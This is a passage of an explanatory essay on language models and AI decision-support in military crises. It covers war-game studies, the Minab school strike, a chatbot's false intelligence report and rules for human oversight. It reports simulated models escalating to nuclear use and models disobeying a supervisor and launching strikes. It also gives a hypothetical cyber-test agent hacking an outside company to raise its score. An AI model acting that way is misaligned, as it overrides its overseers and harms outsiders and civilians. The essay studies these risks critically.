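Rivera and colleagues scored each country's actions, from −2 for a peaceful gesture to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and some runs included sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. The scores depend on the points assigned to each action, so the raw counts are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them.

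Changing the starting event made much less difference than changing the model. GPT-3.5's average score was between 18 and 22 in all three scenarios, while Claude 2's was between 3 and 7. About 7 per cent of the actions chosen by a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human preferences were nuclear attacks, although the countries had the same goals. One of its explanations read, "We have it! Let's use it." Preference training therefore seems to have added aims that the prompt left out. However, a model without this training also follows instructions poorly, and some of its attacks may have been close to random.

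Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adequately study countries without conflicting goals. The arms races they observed could therefore have come from the models or from the goals in the prompts. They also had no human players, though they note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

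### The same crisis for models and experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in *Human vs. Machine*. The experts played a two-move war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and the models then simulated the players. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly susceptible to how the scenario was framed.

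The researchers also varied the instructions and asked the models to simulate discussions between players. The simulated players hardly engaged with one another, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or personal preferences. This matters for political advice because a headquarters includes a political adviser partly so that somebody with a different background will object. A model that writes every part in the discussion may give all the speakers the same view.

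When a model's choices differ from the experts', that is a reason not to use the model in place of experts, and Lamparth and colleagues advise against any such use in the real world. The model's choices are not necessarily mistakes, though, since nobody knows how the crisis would have ended.

### Political facts without an aim

War games take a long time to run, so researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI on a multiple-choice test. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Inserting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

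Some of these scenarios include the kind of fact that a targeting database leaves out. In one, a trade deal would lower car prices, but labour organisations fear that jobs will move abroad and are pressing their government to reject it. The model must decide whether to join the deal for its economic benefits or reject it because of domestic politics. The prompt does not specify what the government wants most, how strong the unions are or when the next election is, so the model has to choose its own w with little to base it on.

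Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The test had no correct answers and no experts for comparison, so it shows that models make different trade-offs but not which are better. A ministry that switched models could change the slant of the advice it receives without intending to.

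### A game that rewards escalation

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested newer models in a longer crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which could differ from what they had announced.

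At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above limited nuclear strikes, so some of these games may have included only threats. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a random accident built into the game then escalated. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

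The game's rules encouraged these results, which look like terrible judgement. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. Payne treats territory as a stand-in for every kind of strategic advantage, including influence and alliance commitments. Under the rules, a forceful action therefore never drives an ally away, as it does in the coalition example. The rules also give no reward for keeping civilians alive.

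The models did not receive the numerical values of the actions, and Payne notes that the code did not state the players' ultimate goal. However, the models could track changes in the territorial balance, and the prompts described the consequences of weakness in detail. In the alliance scenario, three allies are watching for any sign that the leader will back down, and none is worried that the leader will go too far. A model that escalated to please these allies was using the political context in its prompt.

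GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from one scenario to another, as the table shows. On Payne's scale, 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is a nuclear attack on cities.

| Scenario | What the prompt emphasises | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | Partners will defect if the leader looks weak | None | 125–250 |
| Power transition | Failure will confirm or hasten the country's decline | None | 175–450 |
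| Resource race | The side with more territory at the end takes everything | 15 turns | 450–725 |
| Standoff | Failure will be a major strategic defeat | 12 turns | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | Defeat will destroy the country's political system | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | Only decisive nuclear action can ensure survival | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of its games with one. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure, but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. The resource race is better evidence for his explanation than the first-strike scenario, whose prompt is practically an instruction to launch. There is no reference to nuclear weapons in the resource race prompt, and GPT-5.2 still used them. But that prompt also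 adds a winner-takes-all rule, and the result comes from only two games.

In the scenarios without deadlines, GPT-5.2 described its aim as recovering territory while avoiding nuclear use. Payne suggests that training on human preferences made it want to avoid nuclear use, and considers this restraint contrary to its strategic interests. The restraint is contrary to those interests only if territory is all that matters. A leader who loses a province but avoids a nuclear war may have made the better choice. Counting only wins leaves out other outcomes that matter, as does evaluating a bail judge only by missed court dates.

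How far the models escalated depended on more than the rules. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while the game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. Each side's prompt was the same in both games, so the models must have had different aims or different judgement.

### Changing the country and the stakes

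*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest test so far. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of responses and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, just under half of the games would include it. Payne's models therefore seem to have used nuclear weapons far more readily, even after allowing for the number of decisions. The models were not all the same, but his scoring rules and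 an opponent's repeated provocations are likely reasons for the difference.

The scenarios did not set an explicit aim, but the researchers varied the context by changing which country the model advised and how high the stakes were. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

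Some of the variation between countries may be sensible. Pakistan's policy threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the sampled responses about China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The models were filling in political context that the scenario left out, and the 2026 benchmark does not describe the variation as bias. But models can fill in a published policy much more easily than a private promise to an ally.

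The models were also inconsistent. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to the same question matched only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. The facts and the aim were the same in every run, so a poor objective or missing information cannot explain the inconsistency. A model that changes its recommendation when given the same briefing does not have a stable judgement. Consistency is not enough, however, because Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also chose nuclear use most often.

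Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) mentions simulations in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. A model that disobeyed in this way would have exceeded its authority even if its reading of the crisis were sound.

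### The case for the models

People also escalate crises and misread their opponents. Payne compares GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate its rivals to the way leaders misjudged one another before the First World War. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that psychologists have found many obstacles to clear judgement, particularly when lives are at stake. Human restraint also depends on circumstances. Rivera and colleagues cite research on earlier war games in which heavy reliance on computers made the use of nuclear weapons more likely, perhaps because the computers did not account for non-material costs.

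Models may be good at some parts of advising in a crisis. In Payne's games, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs to 1,000, with almost no overall bias towards expecting too much or too little aggression. No people made the same forecasts, so it is hard to tell whether Claude did better than a human adviser would. The earlier CSIS benchmark also cites a war game in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

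Multiple-choice tests may also make models look cruder than they are. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of nuclear questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms control responses. They often proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions. All 14 of the arms control proposals involved conditional cooperation, which the original test could not record.

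This supports using a model to suggest options and possible responses to them, while people weigh the options. A staff officer could ask for ten ways to deal with the headquarters and each ally's likely reaction. The model could help without knowing w, although the officer might overlook any option it left out. Researchers would need to give the same crisis to teams of experts with and without a model to find out whether such help improves decisions. Jensen and colleagues recommend this kind of research.

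### Allies who exist only in the prompt

In all of these simulations, the people whose support is at stake exist only as text. The allies in Payne's simulation cannot call the leader, ask for something in return, or leave. In the simulation by Rivera and colleagues, every country is a copy of the same model, so an ally has the same training as the leader trying to understand it. The 2026 benchmark leaves out current alliances so that the researchers can swap countries freely. It also offers no option to consult an ally or request more information, so it cannot test whether a model would have asked the right question.

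The players in a simulation also don't have to live with the result. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack anything like it. The experts who played the game about China had little to fear either. Comparing them with a model shows how each behaves in a game. Real leaders may be more careful than both, or may take greater risks because their own position depends on the outcome.

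A researcher could usefully add the coalition partner's warning to any of these scenarios and see which models change their advice. But the researcher would also have to decide what the partner does if the commander bombs the town anyway. A real government might leave the coalition, protest and stay, or demand something nobody had thought of, and it might not know which until its voters reacted.

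## Incidents in which context was missing

Real incidents have consequences that simulations lack, but governments and companies seldom publish full accounts of them. Much of the evidence comes from leaks and from journalists whose sources have an interest in how the story is told. The most detailed recent case is a strike on a school, in which databases, software and many people in succession all relied on the same mistaken record.

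### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Military Times gives at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175.

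The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Bloomberg relied on officials who took part in it, spoke anonymously and could share only some of what they knew. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from their accounts, which outsiders cannot check.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US intelligence had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2017, walls and separate entrances seem to have divided the school from the base. A commercially available satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and the school had its own website. The old classification was wrong for the school building, although a naval installation was still operating less than 100 yards away.

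An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the military's main database for developing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as dating from the 1980s and still relying heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The missing information was publicly available on the internet and was also in an American intelligence system, but it was not in the one record that targeting staff used.

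The military reviewed the building several times without correcting that record. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complained that officials had repeatedly revalidated the school as a legitimate target, and asked what procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show a school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because a picture taken seven years before the strike should also have shown the football pitch. The full inquiry might explain the discrepancy.

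### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the target list. The United States was not responding to an attack, and Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from rushing to respond when there is no time to plan.

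Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check takes an analyst two hours per target to compare its record with a new image. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 hours, or one five-day week for 50 analysts. That is a short delay when the attacker chooses the date the war begins, but there may not have been enough analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs.

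Planners used the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. Staff had once spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the aims of the operation. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The Minab site was entered under its old classification, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day.

Given that record, the recommendation may have been reasonable. The Guard's naval division was high on planners' list of forces to paralyse, and a ranking by military value would put its facilities near the top. Maven ranked a building that its data described wrongly, and the available reporting does not establish that it misread an image or invented anything.

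Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's denial and the officials' complaint can both be correct, because software can meet the terms of its contract while its users skip a check that they believe it performs.

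### Many reviews of one record

The recommendation then went through the military's usual sequence of reviews by intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in the classification stayed high throughout. A lawyer who asked whether the law allows an attack on a Revolutionary Guard naval facility would have answered that question correctly, but the facility was no longer there.

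Extra reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose that anyone who examines a new image of the site has an even chance of recognising a school. If five reviewers each study a different new image independently, the chance that all five miss the school is about 3 per cent. If one studies a new image and the other four read the database entry, the chance rises to 50 per cent. If all five read the entry, they will all miss the school, and adding more reviewers who read the same entry would not help.

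The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence itself. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Central Command used the procedure.

There is also evidence that commanders knew the records were unreliable. According to Common Dreams, CNN reported in July that senior officers had been warned that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, but had bypassed the warnings for "expediency". CNN's three sources believed this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

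If the sources are right, missing information explains only part of the failure. The commanders did not know that this building was a school, but they knew that some of their records were probably wrong, and they decided that speed was worth the risk. A connected database would have identified the building as a school, but the commanders would still have had to decide how many days of delay to accept to find errors like this one.

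After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm, whose job included raising that question. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. They include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, which might have turned up the school, since it had a website. Bloomberg's reporting leaves open whether a review would have caught the error, and a team that started from the same database could have repeated it.

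### Blame, and a change to the software

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials blamed people for the disaster, pointing to stale data that people had compiled and fed to Maven. Shanahan also blamed people, saying a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

They are right about where the error began, since it predates the military's reliance on Maven by years. But officials from the inquiry list overreliance on AI among the causes, along with the old intelligence, the schedule and the staff cuts. People did not correct the record, and other people then relied on software to detect the error. Attributing the incident only to "human error" leaves out this second failure, which might not have happened if the staff had known that neither people nor software was checking the age of the data.

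A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. In the mission's view, US forces were reckless, not just negligent, because they aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission's account of the intelligence also differs from Bloomberg's. It says US forces failed to verify information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. An old classification and a bad recent tip could both have contributed, but they call for different remedies, because a better database would not have corrected a false report about where a commander was that morning.

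The US government has published nothing that would settle the matter. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the nearly finished inquiry report until after the elections, and that both houses of Congress were drafting provisions to force its release. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) still had to rely on the available evidence when they analysed the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying reporting by *The Atlantic*, noted that the causes had still not been disclosed.

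Palantir has changed Maven so that it can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that this has already caught some anomalies. The idea is sound, because software can flag a building that nobody has looked at since 2019 without identifying it as a school. The Decoder mentions a related proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

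Such a check can still use only the records it can access, so it would miss the analyst's note until somebody connects the system that holds it. Before the strike, staff wrongly believed that Maven checked for stale intelligence. Maven now does some checking, though nobody has published how much, and this gives staff more reason to skip the check themselves.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

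In September 2026, CNN reported another incident from the same war, this one without casualties. A US intelligence analyst asked an AI chatbot about data on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the claim into the standard format for intelligence reports, and sent it up the chain of command, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

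Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found that a chatbot had produced the claim, and called off the operation. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), one of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". Central Command did not immediately comment.

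The data at Minab was missing a fact, whereas the chatbot on the ship added a false claim. Goldfarb and Lindsay would call the chatbot's error a failure of prediction. More data might not have prevented it, since the chatbot already had access to classified and public sources and drew a conclusion they did not support.

The formatting probably made the error harder to see. A report in the standard format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has weighed the sources, so a reader may be less likely to ask where it came from than they would with a loosely worded chatbot answer. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while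 seeing less of its origins.

The two cases ended differently because the last officials to review the boarding checked the material underlying the finished report and stopped the operation. At Minab, each reviewer took the classification from the record and checked something else, such as whether the strike was lawful. If the officials dealing with the ship had asked only whether the law allowed them to board a vessel carrying nuclear components, they could have approved the operation in good faith.

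Keating points out that CNN does not explain exactly how the error came to light. The prospect of boarding a Chinese ship may have prompted scrutiny that one target among 1,000 did not receive, which would suggest reserving time for decisions with large political consequences. But an official may also have happened to recognise a chatbot's style, in which case the United States was lucky. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had occurred before and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching them.

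### Petrov and the Vincennes

Keating suggests that people who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons imagine somebody like Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites indicated the launch of an American missile and then four more. He reported the alert as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

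Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, a judgment that relied on strategic context about how the United States would fight. He also distrusted the system because it was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites' data included none of this information.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, that the system would detect any attack, and that it gave a false alarm of this kind on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be only about 1 per cent. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. An officer who considered only whether the equipment usually detected missiles would have been far more alarmed. Petrov was much less confident that the alarm was false than these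 numbers imply, and later put the odds at about 50-50.

Context can also mislead. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed the mistake largely to stress and to an unconscious distortion of the data.

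The crew of the Vincennes had plausible reasons to be afraid. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and they had been told that Iran had moved F-14s to the airport the airliner took off from. This information was true and relevant, but it led them to misread what the equipment was correctly measuring. Advice to trust human judgement over the machine would have worked well for Petrov in 1983, when he used what he knew about the situation to question a false signal. It would have worked badly for the Vincennes crew in 1988, because they let what they knew override a true one.

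The remedy in the second case was also different. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the navy look at ways for the ship's large displays to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The crew already had this information and needed to see it in the few minutes available, rather than get another fact from outside.

### A test score and another company's computers

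In all four military cases, the people involved would probably have made a better decision if their beliefs had been more accurate. But a system with accurate beliefs can still do harm if its objective omits a goal. CNA reported that Hugging Face was hacked during OpenAI's testing, and an omitted goal is one possible explanation. A hypothetical test shows how this could happen.

Suppose a company scores an AI agent on its skill at cyberattacks. The score is a proxy for that skill and includes no penalty for harming outsiders.

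If breaking into another company's computers would raise the score, nothing in the objective counts against it. The agent may know who owns the computers and attack them anyway.

In the Minab case, connecting Maven to more databases would have helped planners who wanted to avoid schools. The same remedy could make matters worse when an agent's objective leaves out the owners of the systems it is connected to, because access to more systems gives the agent more to interfere with.

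After a real incident, investigators could find it hard to tell whether the cause was an omitted goal or something else. The agent might have lacked a fact and mistaken the other company's computers for part of the test. If the testers had relied on isolation to keep the agent away from outsiders, both their containment and their objective would have failed.

### Unknown rates and untested alternatives

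These incidents do not show how often people or machines get such decisions right. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, with Maven helping to identify the priorities. The error rate would be less than 0.01 per cent if Minab were the only target with a badly outdated record, and about 1 per cent if there were 130 such targets. Most of those 130 errors could have gone unnoticed, because a strike on a misidentified empty warehouse does not lead to a UN inquiry.

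The published accuracy figures do not fill this gap. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. But the Minab site seems to have entered the process from a database, so these figures describe a different task. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to identify Hamas targets in Gaza, made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. Judging that figure requires knowing how often officers working from the same intelligence would have been wrong without Lavender.

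The public also hears about only some incidents. If a supervisor finds a chatbot's claim about a ship absurd and deletes it, the incident doesn't make the news. The same is true when an official acts on a false report that nobody ever checks. Petrov is famous because he was right in an extraordinary situation, and there is no list of officers who dismissed warnings that turned out to be true.

It is equally hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. Without Maven, the Minab record would have been just as wrong. Several reviews since 2019 had already missed the error, so more time alone might not have saved the school. But planners without Maven might have managed only a few hundred targets on the first day, and the school might not have been among them. A larger civilian-harm team might have found the school's website, or it might have trusted the database. If US forces had boarded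 the Chinese ship, Beijing might have retaliated or only protested. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted that the five missiles were real.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed the early use of Project Maven in US operations in Somalia and found increased civilian harm, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), disputes the claim that AI made targeting more accurate. But the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the increase in harm cannot be attributed to the software alone.

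The military could learn more by examining its own files than outsiders can by studying its disasters. For every proposed target, staff could record who looked at new evidence, who relied on the existing entry, and whether either changed the decision. They could also have a separate team check a random sample of approved targets from scratch before any strike. If a sample of 300 contained no serious errors, the true rate of such errors would probably be below 1 per cent. If the team found three misidentified schools, the military would have reason to stop and check the rest.

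## Rules that leave the decision to a person, and whether they work

To address dangers like these, laws and policies on AI often require that a person make the decision, or at least be able to reverse it. This helps only if the person can recognise a wrong recommendation and has the time and authority to reject it.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirement, which covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, two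 competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

The article does not set a standard for how effective the oversight has to be, such as a share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch or a minimum time for examining an output. Its purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a welfare office could probably comply even if its reviewers ignored other goals, such as keeping public support for a benefit. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the targeting system in the coalition example.

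These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, toys and lifts, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires only awareness of the bias and places the duty on the system's provider. Automation bias also depends on motivation and on how an office organises its work, which the provider does not control. Enforcement will also be difficult, because to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, a regulator would have to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many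 decisions nobody can know that.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of ...". The directive does not define the appropriate level, which can differ between a ship's missile defences and an armed drone. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But decision support software like Maven is not obviously a weapon, even though it influences which targets a commander considers.

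In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Keating notes. This rule is much clearer than the other two because it reserves a single decision for people in every case. It does not cover the information those people receive, so a leader who ordered a launch because of a false report, like the one about the Chinese ship, would not have broken the rule.

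### Green's objection

The best-known criticism of such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, in which Green (2021) examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. The research he reviews suggests that people often follow wrong advice, have trouble judging how reliable an algorithm is, and sometimes override it in ways that make decisions less accurate or less fair. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can then adopt the system, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm it does.

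The evidence from bail hearings supports the first argument, but the argument does not hold everywhere, since the social workers in Grimon and Mills's later trial used a risk score well. The second argument is harder to test because a researcher would need to know which algorithms agencies would have rejected without the promise of a human reviewer.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for a decision, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirically that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The agency would learn early whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Public review could also reveal an omitted goal, because people affected by a policy can complain that it ignores something they care about. Public review would help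 less with military targeting, where governments keep most of the relevant facts secret.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop", which they compare to the greenwashing of polluting products. The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to a controller that sends instructions back, because a person can be part of that loop. Software that recommends whom to detain has no such loop, and the person supposedly in it may only receive information.

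They also describe a legal incentive to add a token reviewer, since some protections in EU data law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing. Buyers would be sensible to ask suppliers these questions, although the answer may only be that nobody has measured the effect.

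### What effective oversight would need

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. In response, they try to specify what good oversight would be, and define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Under this definition, having a reviewer present is not enough.

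Gaube and colleagues also want oversight at several levels. Reviewers correct individual outputs as they appear, developers look for patterns over weeks and change the system, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. In the coalition example, a reviewing officer can block one strike. If a developer notices that officers keep blocking strikes near towns that matter to allies, the developer can add coalition unity to the objective, which helps with every later strike. This is a plausible way to find omitted goals, but Gaube and colleagues offer it as a framework and do not test whether it reduces harm.

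*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. The reviewers at Minab lacked the knowledge to recognise the risk, even if they had the power to stop the strike.

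Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers across two exercises, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. Their preference does not prove that this approach catches more errors. It would also miss an error in a case that looked easy, and the headquarters would look easy if the system had no diplomatic data.

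### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects people. The 2025 trial in Pakistan involved 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

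Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

This result is evidence against a rule that relies on awareness of automation bias, since these physicians had received far more than a warning. But the comparison group had correct advice, so part of the difference between the groups is the benefit of that advice. A third group with no AI would have shown how much harm the wrong advice did. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so the training may have reduced the harm without this showing in the results.

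Real systems are rarely wrong half the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 observations, which is 0.2 per cent of the total and 10 per cent of those where the model was wrong.

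The harm from automation bias depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often people follow wrong advice. The trial in Pakistan provides evidence about the second, and the pathology trial gives an idea of what happens when errors are rare. But the researchers in the pathology trial were testing their own model, and a reviewer who sees more than 40 correct predictions for every wrong one may become less alert over the years, which a short trial would not detect.

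### Loss of skill

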